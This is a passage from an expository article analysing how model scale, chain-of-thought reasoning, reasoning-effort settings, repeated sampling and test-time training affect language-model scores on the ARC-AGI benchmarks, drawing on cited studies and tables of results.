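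| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 50% | 2 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 54% | 3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 175 billion | 60% | 11 |
| text-davinci-002 | unpublished | 69% | 64 |
| text-davinci-003 | unpublished | 75% | 85 |

From Ada to text-davinci-001, the sequence scores rise steadily while the ARC scores stay close to zero. So these models were getting better at abstract patterns, but ARC was too hard to show most of the improvement.

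Size is a weaker explanation for the last three rows. OpenAI used the name "davinci" for its largest GPT-3 models, so the three versions were probably about equally large. Yet the number of ARC puzzles solved rose almost eightfold, from 11 to 85, without extended reasoning. Most of that gain presumably came from changes in the training data and in the training after pretraining.

Scores also depend on how the tester writes out the puzzle. Mirchandani and colleagues noted that language models had seemed to score near zero on ARC in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and traced this to a format that put the digits of a grid next to each other. A model might then read "86" as one token and "68" as an unrelated one, which hides that the two cells have swapped places. Some early scores of zero may partly reflect this problem.

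### The 50,000-fold argument

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, made the best-known case that scale failed on them in a talk on 16 June 2025, released as Y Combinator's *François Chollet* (2025). According to a written summary with the same title and year, computation had grown 50,000-fold since the release of ARC-AGI-1, but scores had only risen from 0% to about 10%. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 scored about 10%, while people score more than 95%. Chollet concluded that pretraining scale alone does not produce fluid intelligence, by which he means the ability to adapt to new problems.

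The factor of 50,000 makes most sense as growth in training computation since 2019. By the 6 × N × D rule, GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train. 50,000 times that is 1.6 × 10²⁸, far more than anyone is thought to have used to train a model by mid-2025, so the starting point is probably a 2019 model such as GPT-2. The 0% score is for GPT-3, which came out a year later, but GPT-2 would hardly have done better. Chollet's factor covers data as well as size. If developers had increased both equally, each would have grown about 220-fold.

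Scores on the commonsense suites rose by 36 to 61 corrected points over a 1,400-fold increase in computation, while scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by about 10 points over a much larger increase.

GPT-4.5 differs from GPT-2 in more than size, because OpenAI also changed the data, the design and the later stages of training. These changes probably raised the ARC score, as they seem to have done for the davinci models. If so, scale alone would explain less than 10 points, which strengthens Chollet's case.

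The exact scores are less reliable. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports Mirchandani and colleagues' best result as 6.75% on the public evaluation puzzles, which is higher than the 5% that ARC Prize later recorded for GPT-4o, a newer model. ARC Prize used different puzzles and prompts, and the public puzzles may have been in the training data, so a difference of a few points means little. But these factors can't explain the 85-point gap between GPT-4.5 and people.

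### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

A more serious objection is that a low, nearly flat line need not stay flat. The GPT-3 series contains a good example. Brown and colleagues also tested their models on arithmetic and on recovering words spelled backwards, with these few-shot scores:

| Parameters | Three-digit addition | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.17% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 0.24% |
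| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 0.30% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 0.42% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.44% |

The first three rows gave little reason to expect addition and reversed words to turn out differently. With more scale, accuracy on addition rose from under 1% to 80%, while accuracy on reversed words barely changed. A score of 10% on ARC-AGI-1 could in principle have been like the addition score at 13 billion parameters, which rose with further scaling.

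In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method creates most such jumps. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as a power of its size N. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If an answer has L tokens, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent, then the probability of a correct answer is p^L, as in the earlier example of a 10 by 10 grid.

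They tested the idea on GPT-3 models adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Performance appeared to jump as the models got larger when they scored answers by exact match, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. By generating more test questions, they also found that the small models' exact-match scores were low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the jumps that other researchers had identified appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for coming close.

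ARC requires an exact match on answers of up to 900 cells, so the objection has some force here. The LLaMA results include direct evidence of hidden progress. Between 7 and 33 billion parameters, the share of answers with the right grid size rose from 25% to 54%, while the share of solved puzzles rose by less than one point. On one puzzle, the second-largest LLaMA model skipped a row and got one yellow cell wrong. It received no credit, like the smaller models that had failed to produce a coherent grid.

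But the formula supports scale less strongly than this suggests. It implies that −ln(score) falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size, whatever the length of the answer. For LLaMA's first attempts, it fell by about a quarter, from 4.74 to 3.55. At that rate, a model like LLaMA would need between five and six more tenfold increases to solve half the puzzles, and about 16 to reach 97%. If the number of solved puzzles instead kept tripling with each tenfold increase, three more would be enough. The results rest on only 7 and 23 solved puzzles, which is too few to tell which curve is right.

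The formula would also have failed badly on three-digit addition. Applied to the scores at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, it gives a score of 50% only after about 14 more tenfold increases in model size. GPT-3 passed 50% after less than one and a half. Steady improvement per token doesn't seem to explain this jump, unless the low scores were too noisy to extrapolate from.

Several other studies give reasons to doubt that scoring explains all the jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models during pretraining on two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. Performance improved only after the loss dropped below a certain level, even when the researchers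 measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump.

Chollet's observation holds whichever side of this dispute is right, but his inference from it is weaker either way. If progress is smooth underneath, exact-match scoring hides it, and if there are real thresholds, a model may be just below one. The scores do show that the pretraining of the day, at the largest scale anyone had tried, left single-pass models far short of people on ARC-AGI-1.

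### Newer models without extended reasoning

Grok 3 scored 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4.5 scored about 10%. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 both scored 0%, according to The Decoder. These models come from different companies, so the weakness is not specific to OpenAI's recipe. But when two models both score zero, we can't tell whether one came closer than the other.

ARC Prize has not changed its position since then. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that the latest models without test-time adaptation still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The blogger mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, describes such models as stuck below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores that low on ARC-AGI-2 could still mean real progress on ARC-AGI-1. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores on ARC-AGI-1 were typically two to three times as high as on ARC-AGI-2, so a model that scores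 8% on ARC-AGI-2 might score around 20% on ARC-AGI-1, twice GPT-4.5's score.

Even a score like that would not measure pretraining alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses the label "Base LLMs" for standard models that answer without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, but their developers trained these models further after pretraining. They may also have trained them on many ARC-like puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a model could learn from millions of generated puzzles with worked solutions until it needed little or no adaptation at test time. A single-pass model trained this way might do well on ARC-AGI-1 without being any larger than one that fails.

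## Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

A size series varies scale but leaves reasoning out. To test reasoning, an experiment can keep a model's weights fixed and vary how much it reasons before answering. This removes most of the differences between one company's model and another's, which can easily produce a false result. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models at giving emotional support. The reasoning models scored about two points lower, and the paper first concluded that training a model to reason made it worse at this. It withdrew the claim after 11 comparisons, with thinking switched on and off within the same models, showed no effect.

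### Worked steps in the prompt

The early tests used ordinary language models and changed only the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few lines of reasoning to each example in a few-shot prompt, so that the model would write similar steps before its own answer. Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

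With written reasoning, PaLM reached 75.6% on StrategyQA, where the previous best was 69.4%, but it gained almost nothing on CommonsenseQA. The difference may come from the kinds of questions in each test. One StrategyQA question is whether a pear would sink in water, which a model can work out by recalling the density of a pear and comparing it with that of water. One CommonsenseQA question is where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and one of the options is "populated areas". The written reasoning for this question is little more than a statement that populated areas have a lot of people. Writing that down is no easier than picking the answer, and the trophy sentence seems more like this question than the one about the pear.

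The method improved scores only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". PaLM got nearly all of these right when it wrote out the steps. Small models failed even though the prompt showed them the exact procedure, so success on this task required both scale and reasoning.

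Wei and colleagues also checked whether the content of the steps mattered. On GSM8K, they had the model write a row of dots before answering, or give its reasoning only after the answer. Neither did better than ordinary prompting.

In their 2024 meta-analysis *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared written reasoning with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments.

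| Type of task | Average gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| All other types together | 0.7 points |

Published comparisons may favour tasks where reasoning helps, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning added up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on WinoGrande, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

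They then split formal problem-solving into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, such as solving those equations. Written reasoning mostly helped with execution, and a conventional solver program was even better at that part. An ARC puzzle is formal in this sense, because a short program can usually express its rule. That suggests reasoning should help, but the model first has to find the rule, which is more like planning.

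The meta-analysis covers models that wrote out steps because they were prompted to. Sprague and colleagues suggested that models trained more heavily to reason might do better outside mathematics. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, the same month as the meta-analysis.

### Training the same model both ways

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, tested the effect of training models to reason, with unusually tight controls. They used a large Qwen model that can answer with or without reasoning, and collected both kinds of answer to the same 1.6 million questions. They then took five smaller pretrained models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each on the answers with reasoning and another on the answers without it. Both versions of each small model therefore had the same pretraining, questions and teacher.

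On mathematics and free-form questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoned answers matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on direct ones. The smaller model also wrote longer answers, so the comparison does not hold compute equal. On general multiple-choice tests, including WinoGrande, the benefit was small or inconsistent. Below 1.5 billion parameters, direct answers worked about as well as reasoned ones. Raising the share of reasoned answers in the training data above 25% did not improve results further on these tests.

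This agrees with Sprague and colleagues about commonsense, but it lowers the estimate of how much scale reasoning needs. In 2022, a model needed about 100 billion parameters to benefit from writing out its steps. The models that Boizard and colleagues trained on maths questions began to benefit on maths at about 1.5 billion. Suitable training can evidently replace much of that scale, at least when a larger model supplies the reasoning to imitate.

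In August 2026, Hariri and colleagues released over 1.4 million sampled reasoning attempts and also tested 27 models on general knowledge and symbolic tasks. The data is less informative about commonsense than its size suggests, because every model reasoned on every question in those tasks, leaving no scores without reasoning for comparison. They did vary reasoning effort on mathematics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made 80 attempts at each of 186 competition problems at each of three effort settings, and a second model, which had not seen the correct answers, picked one attempt per problem.

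| Reasoning effort | At least one of 80 attempts correct | Chosen attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| Medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| High | 93.5% | 81.7% |

Even choosing perfectly among the 80 low-effort attempts would have scored 72.6%, slightly less than the imperfect method scored on the medium-effort attempts. Longer reasoning therefore seems to find some solutions that many short attempts miss, although the difference is only six problems. Moving from medium to high effort made hardly any new problems solvable. About 16% of the high-effort attempts reached the 81,920-token limit, so a higher limit might have helped.

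### Reasoning as a way of remembering

Reasoning can help models recall facts as well as work through formal steps. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B simple but obscure questions, such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning on, the models found answers that they almost never found with it off, even over many attempts.

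Part of the gain from reasoning did not depend on what the models wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model still did substantially better than with reasoning off. A short list of related facts from the original reasoning was enough to produce most of the gain. For example, listing the first nine kings of Nepal helps a model name the tenth.

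The rows of dots in the 2022 experiment had no such effect. They were only as long as an equation, the models had no training in long reasoning, and the task was arithmetic, so any of these could explain the difference.

Reasoning can help models recall facts, but it adds little on tests of everyday knowledge. This is probably because the commonsense suites use facts that appear so often in ordinary text that a large model can recall them without reasoning first. The gains that Gekhman and Herzig measured were on facts that a model has stored but can't easily recall.

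Results on other tests that people find easy are mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on tests of working out what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one test, but on another, each did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations on the characters in a text and found that turning thinking on made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's score and sometimes lowered Qwen3.6-27B's.

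### GPT-4o and o1-preview on ARC

The gain from reasoning on ARC-AGI-1 was modest at first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave these models the same basic prompt:

| Model | Trained for long reasoning | Unpublished puzzles | Public puzzles | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
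| o1-preview | Yes | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |

The usual evidence that reasoning helped is o1-preview's 13-point lead over GPT-4o, but we can't assume that all of that lead came from thinking for longer, because they are different models. Even without long reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nine points above GPT-4o. It tied with o1-preview on the public puzzles in less than a tenth of the time, and it beat o1-mini, which took ten times as long.

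In a much better controlled result on the same page, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and ran them on the demonstrations to check which ones worked. This scored 43%, compared with 5% to 9% when GPT-4o answered directly. Greenblatt did not retrain the model, so its direct score was not the limit of what its pretraining could support. Prompting and ordinary code account for part of the gain, and the method samples many programs and checks them rather than using one long chain of thought. Still, a gain of more than 30 points is large compared with anything the GPT-3 series gained on ARC from size.

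However, the search was inefficient. The score rose by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled, and ARC Prize estimated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

### The same model at several effort settings

Reasoning effort settings allow a closer comparison because the weights and puzzles stay the same. The scores in the table are for unpublished puzzles and come from four ARC Prize sources: *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), a mid-2025 comparison of reasoning systems, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

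| Model | Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Low | 21% | 1.6% |
| | Medium | 42% | 2.3% |
| | High | 58.7% | 6.1% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Low | 41% | 1.9% |
| | Medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| | High | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (July 2026) | Low | 84% | 46% |
| | High | 87% | 56% |
| | Max | 89% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | High | 97.5% | 88.3% |
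| | Max | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The high-effort scores for o3 and o4-mini come from the mid-2025 comparison, because the first attempt to measure them failed. In April, o3 at high effort returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before timing out or failing, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize left the 82% score off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. This was the right decision, as the later score was 21 points lower.

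For the 2025 models, raising reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled o4-mini's score on ARC-AGI-1 and added 20 points to o3's. o3 scored about twice as high as o4-mini at low effort, but the two were almost level at high effort. On ARC-AGI-2, neither scored above 6.5% at any setting. More reasoning evidently helped these models only on puzzles that were already within their abilities.

Anthropic and Google let users set a thinking budget, a limit on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.9% on ARC-AGI-2, while the more expensive Claude Opus 4 scored 35.7% and 8.6%. The budget does not always control the amount of reasoning. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at 80 cents per puzzle with a budget of 1,000 tokens, and 3.8% at 81 cents without a stated budget. ARC Prize found that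 Gemini followed budgets only loosely and that Claude followed them more closely.

### What changed by 2026

DeepSeek's 2026 model scored higher on both ARC-AGI tests at low effort than GPT-5, one of the leading models of mid-2025, did at high effort. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 at high effort scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1, at 51 cents per puzzle, and 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2. At low effort, the DeepSeek model scored 84% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46% on ARC-AGI-2. Even at maximum effort, it cost two cents per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

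The effort setting now affects the ARC-AGI-1 score much less than the choice of model does. Switching from o3 to DeepSeek, both at low effort, adds 43 points, while raising the DeepSeek model from low to maximum effort adds five. Through training, developers have raised scores at every effort setting, including those with the least reasoning. Reasoning at length may have been necessary for a high score in December 2024, but by July 2026 a cheap model could get most of the way to a high score with the smallest amount of reasoning available.

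Extra reasoning still helps on ARC-AGI-1, but the gain now looks small because few failures are left to remove. The DeepSeek model's failure rate there fell from 16% at low effort to 11% at maximum effort, a 31% reduction. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 54% to 38.6%, a similar reduction of 29%. Going from low to high effort cut o3's failure rate on ARC-AGI-1 by 34%. Claude Opus 5 gained nothing on ARC-AGI-1 from maximum effort, but it was already within a percentage point of the apparent ceiling.

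The history of the DeepSeek model suggests that training after pretraining played a large part in the change. *V4 Flash 0731* replaced a preview from April, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the update as a new round of fine-tuning on an unchanged architecture. Both versions have 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which combines many tests, the old version scored 40 and the new one about 50. The index is not an ARC score, so these figures don't measure how much the update improved ARC performance.

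The larger model in the same family, DeepSeek V4 Pro, offers a rough check on the effect of size. ARC Prize's *Results* lists its August 2026 version at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, against 89.0% and 61.4% for the smaller Flash model. At this stage, extra size made almost no difference on either test. But both models had extensive pretraining, and these results don't suggest that a model without it could have learned the same skill from fine-tuning.

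### Why low effort is not a single pass

A model on a low setting still writes a chain of thought, so the 84% shouldn't be read as the score of a model that hardly reasons. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 cost $1.22 per puzzle at low effort and $2.52 at medium, so low effort used roughly half as much computation as medium. o4-mini cost 5 cents at low effort and 23 cents at medium. Each company also defines its own settings, so one model's "low" may involve more reasoning than another's "high".

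The lowest setting may not turn reasoning off either. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families in their fast and thinking modes. The lowest level available for Gemini 3 Flash, "minimal", still used a little reasoning, so the study described its Gemini result as a comparison of minimal thinking with more thinking.

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 has a non-reasoning mode, but ARC Prize's results for it cover only the low, high and max settings. They therefore lack the score that would be the best evidence about single-pass answers on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize has tested a "none" setting on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher at "none" than at "low" in one of two harnesses.

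### What a score with thinking off would measure

Switching off thinking does not undo a model's reinforcement learning, so even a true single-pass score from one of these models would not isolate the effect of pretraining scale. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments with Claude, whose base model (the version before this training) is not available to outsiders.

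Reasoning training after pretraining could raise a model's score even with thinking off. A model that has practised thousands of chains of thought about grids may learn to do some of that work without writing it out. If such a model scored 60% on ARC-AGI-1 with thinking off, the score alone wouldn't show that pretraining scale was responsible, because the skill might have come from the reasoning practice.

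Turning thinking off could also lower the score because the model has learned to answer after thinking and may behave oddly without it. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that had to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Without its reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of equal length changed even more decisions than removing it did, while restoring the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back toward the original ones. The content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect, and much of the disruption came from breaking the format that the model was used to. Part of a large drop on ARC with thinking off could similarly come from the unfamiliar format, in which case the drop would exaggerate how much the reasoning contributes.

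A model with its thinking switched off can also reason in its visible answer. Sprague and colleagues note that systems such as ChatGPT write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem, so they checked that their direct-answer prompts produced the answer early. Such visible reasoning could affect older scores too, since "non-reasoning" models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can describe a grid's pattern before filling it in.

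A cleaner experiment would test a base model, the same model after reasoning training with thinking off, and that trained model with thinking on, and would record the tokens used in each case. Comparing the first two would show what reasoning training had put into the weights. Comparing the last two would show what thinking added at test time, apart from any disruption to the format. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness* suggests using DeepSeek's R1 and V3-base, since both are available to outsiders. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would separate both effects from the effect of pretraining scale.

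## Trading training compute against inference compute

Developers pay for training once and for test-time computation on every question. They can often reach the same score by spending more on one and less on the other, and several studies have measured how much of one is needed to replace the other. The amount depends heavily on how hard the questions are for the model, and on some questions no amount of reasoning is enough. Because extra reasoning can't always replace pretraining, it matters which of the two closed a gap.

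### Exchange rates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of this trade-off by training many agents to play Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. The agents followed the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero and searched through possible continuations before each move, so Jones could vary training and search separately. An agent with ten times the training compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

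Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Epoch AI, 2023) looked for similar trades across several techniques. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique can reduce training compute by about a factor of ten if the model uses 10 to 100 times as much compute per question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* states the same rule in reverse, with ten times the inference compute often worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the usable range of the trade at a few factors of ten, beyond which returns diminish in both directions.

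*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, a model trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while one trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many. That is a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the article gives 1.4.

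The difference in computation is smaller, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If both models were trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, they would have about 290 billion and 91 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model would use about 4.5 times as much computation for the same work. It would have to repeat that work about 40 million times before it used up the 9 × 10²⁴ operations saved in training. A research group that runs a test once should therefore prefer the smaller model, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should usually prefer the larger one.

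### How difficulty changes the rate

Snell and colleagues (2024) compared using computation for training with using it at test time on competition mathematics, holding total computation equal. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra test-time computation let it beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, it helped very little, and training a larger model was a better use of the computation.

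A 2026 study of reasoning models makes it possible to work out how quickly the trade breaks down. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. One task was to add a list of n numbers between 0 and 100. The chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list:

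p ≈ exp(−n/v)

Here v is the length at which the chance has dropped to about 37%. The smallest model had a v of 26.4 and the largest 363.5, and doubling a model's size multiplied v by about 1.6. The larger models did not use noticeably fewer tokens to get a correct answer, so the compute needed for an attempt is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

Suppose the small model can make many independent attempts, each with probability p of being right, and a perfect checker picks out any correct one. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table uses this formula to find how many attempts the small model needs to match one attempt by the large model. It leaves out two constants that adjust the fitted curve for very short and very long lists.

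| Numbers to add | 1.5B model, one attempt | 70B model, one attempt | Attempts the small model needs | Cost, relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | about 1,700 | 36 |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | about 50,000 | about 1,100 |

Using the small model takes less compute when adding 50 numbers, but is impractical for the same task with 300. The comparison also favours the small model by assuming a perfect checker, which would have to compute the sum itself.

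The trade also fails on very easy questions, because a model that nearly always answers correctly on the first attempt gains little from more attempts. More thinking can even do harm. Laber and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic fell as chains of thought grew longer.

An average score can hide the questions that a model never gets right. Suppose a model solves 20% of a test in one attempt. If its chance is 20% on every question, ten attempts with a perfect checker raise the score to 89%. If its chance is 40% on half the questions and zero on the rest, ten attempts raise the score to just under 50%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. This is why Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that scaling inference is often more efficient, but only for tasks that models can solve at all in this way.

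### Training a model with its later use in mind

The studies so far took trained models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what model a developer should train after deciding how much to spend on each answer. One of their two methods adds a term to the loss formula from the first section:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

L now measures how unlikely the model is to get a question right at least once in k samples, and G and g set how much each extra sample helps. Training takes 6 × N × D operations, and drawing k samples takes 2 × N × k for each token generated. So 140 billion operations per token is enough for one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model or ten from a 7-billion-parameter one.

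Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 small models on eight tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then pretrained some models of this kind, which beat conventional ones under the same inference budgets, even after fine-tuning. But all their models had under a billion parameters, and their measure gives credit for one correct sample among many, whether or not a user could recognise it.

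The two methods give different predictions for unlimited samples. In the formula above, the terms for model size and training data remain however large k becomes, so a weak model stays weak. The second method assumes that each question's chance of success comes from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, which implies that any model will eventually solve every question. The data can't show which prediction is right, because after a few thousand samples a question with a one-in-a-million chance of success looks the same as an impossible one.

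Overtraining also makes parameter count a poor measure of how much pretraining a model has had. Alibaba reported pretraining its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At that figure, the version with 4 billion parameters, about one-fortieth the size of GPT-3, took 8.6 × 10²³ operations to pretrain, or 2.7 times as many as GPT-3.

### Was the ability already in the pretrained model?

The strongest early evidence on ARC came from Greenblatt's 2024 experiment with GPT-4o. Greenblatt had the model write about 8,000 programs per puzzle, roughly four times as many as in the version described earlier, and reached about 50% on the public set. GPT-4o scored 9% on that set when it answered directly. If GPT-4o writes a correct program once in 2,000 attempts on average, there is a 98% chance that 8,000 attempts will include at least one.

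*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* addressed the question this result raised, whether frontier models already had the understanding ARC requires and only needed enough prompting to show it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs, then improved the best ones over several rounds. This method scored 53.6%, compared with 14% when the same model answered directly.

Similar methods kept working on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize, a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% in late 2025 at $30 per puzzle, when the best commercial model on its own scored 37.6%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that generated many candidate answers and had a model read 30,000 to 80,000 tokens at a time to compare the full reasoning behind them. The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles, and 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1,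 which its designers had not used in development. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 without an added search system of this kind, so better training soon replaced much of what such systems contributed.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) studied repeated sampling outside ARC. One DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each, and at least one of 250 attempts was right for 56% of them. Software tests can identify a working fix. Where no automatic check existed, majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred samples, even though further sampling kept producing correct answers.

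These results suggest that a lot of ability in pretrained models goes unused, and Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning only brings it out. They compared base models with versions trained this way, mainly on mathematics and code. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds. They concluded that this training made existing solutions more likely but added no new ones and lost some. Training on the outputs of a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ones.

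The first of two main replies was *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the base model never solved, no matter how many attempts it had. This suggests that Yue and colleagues may have tested models whose reinforcement learning was too short or too narrow to add much.

Wen and colleagues (2025) objected instead to the measure, because a base model that makes many attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models outperformed the base models. The objection matters most when answers are easy to guess. On a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. In September 2026, Laber and colleagues still described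 the contribution of reinforcement learning as debated.

ARC would be a good benchmark for settling the question, because a model is very unlikely to guess a whole grid correctly. If a base model solved most puzzles within a few thousand attempts, pretraining would deserve much of the credit for what reasoning models later did. Greenblatt's experiment is close to this test but doesn't replace it, because GPT-4o had already had further training after pretraining and the prompts contained detailed examples of how to reason about grids.

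### Training on the puzzle itself

Unlike sampling and search, test-time training adjusts the model's weights for each puzzle. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, the system can make three small training exercises by hiding one output at a time and learning to predict it from the other two pairs. Rotating the grids and swapping the colours creates more exercises without changing the underlying rule. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) found that test-time training raised accuracy on ARC up to sixfold over a fine-tuned model whose weights stayed fixed. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, from members of the MindsAI and Tufa Labs teams, also argues for test-time training.

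NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, combined this method with a pretrained model. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe how the released version works:

1. The developers start with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and fine-tune it on millions of examples of grid puzzles.
2. For each test puzzle, the system trains a small set of additional weights on that puzzle's demonstrations, leaving the original weights unchanged.
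3. The system then searches for output grids to which the adapted model gives a high probability.
4. It ranks these candidates by how probable they remain when the puzzle is rotated or reflected, and submits the best two.

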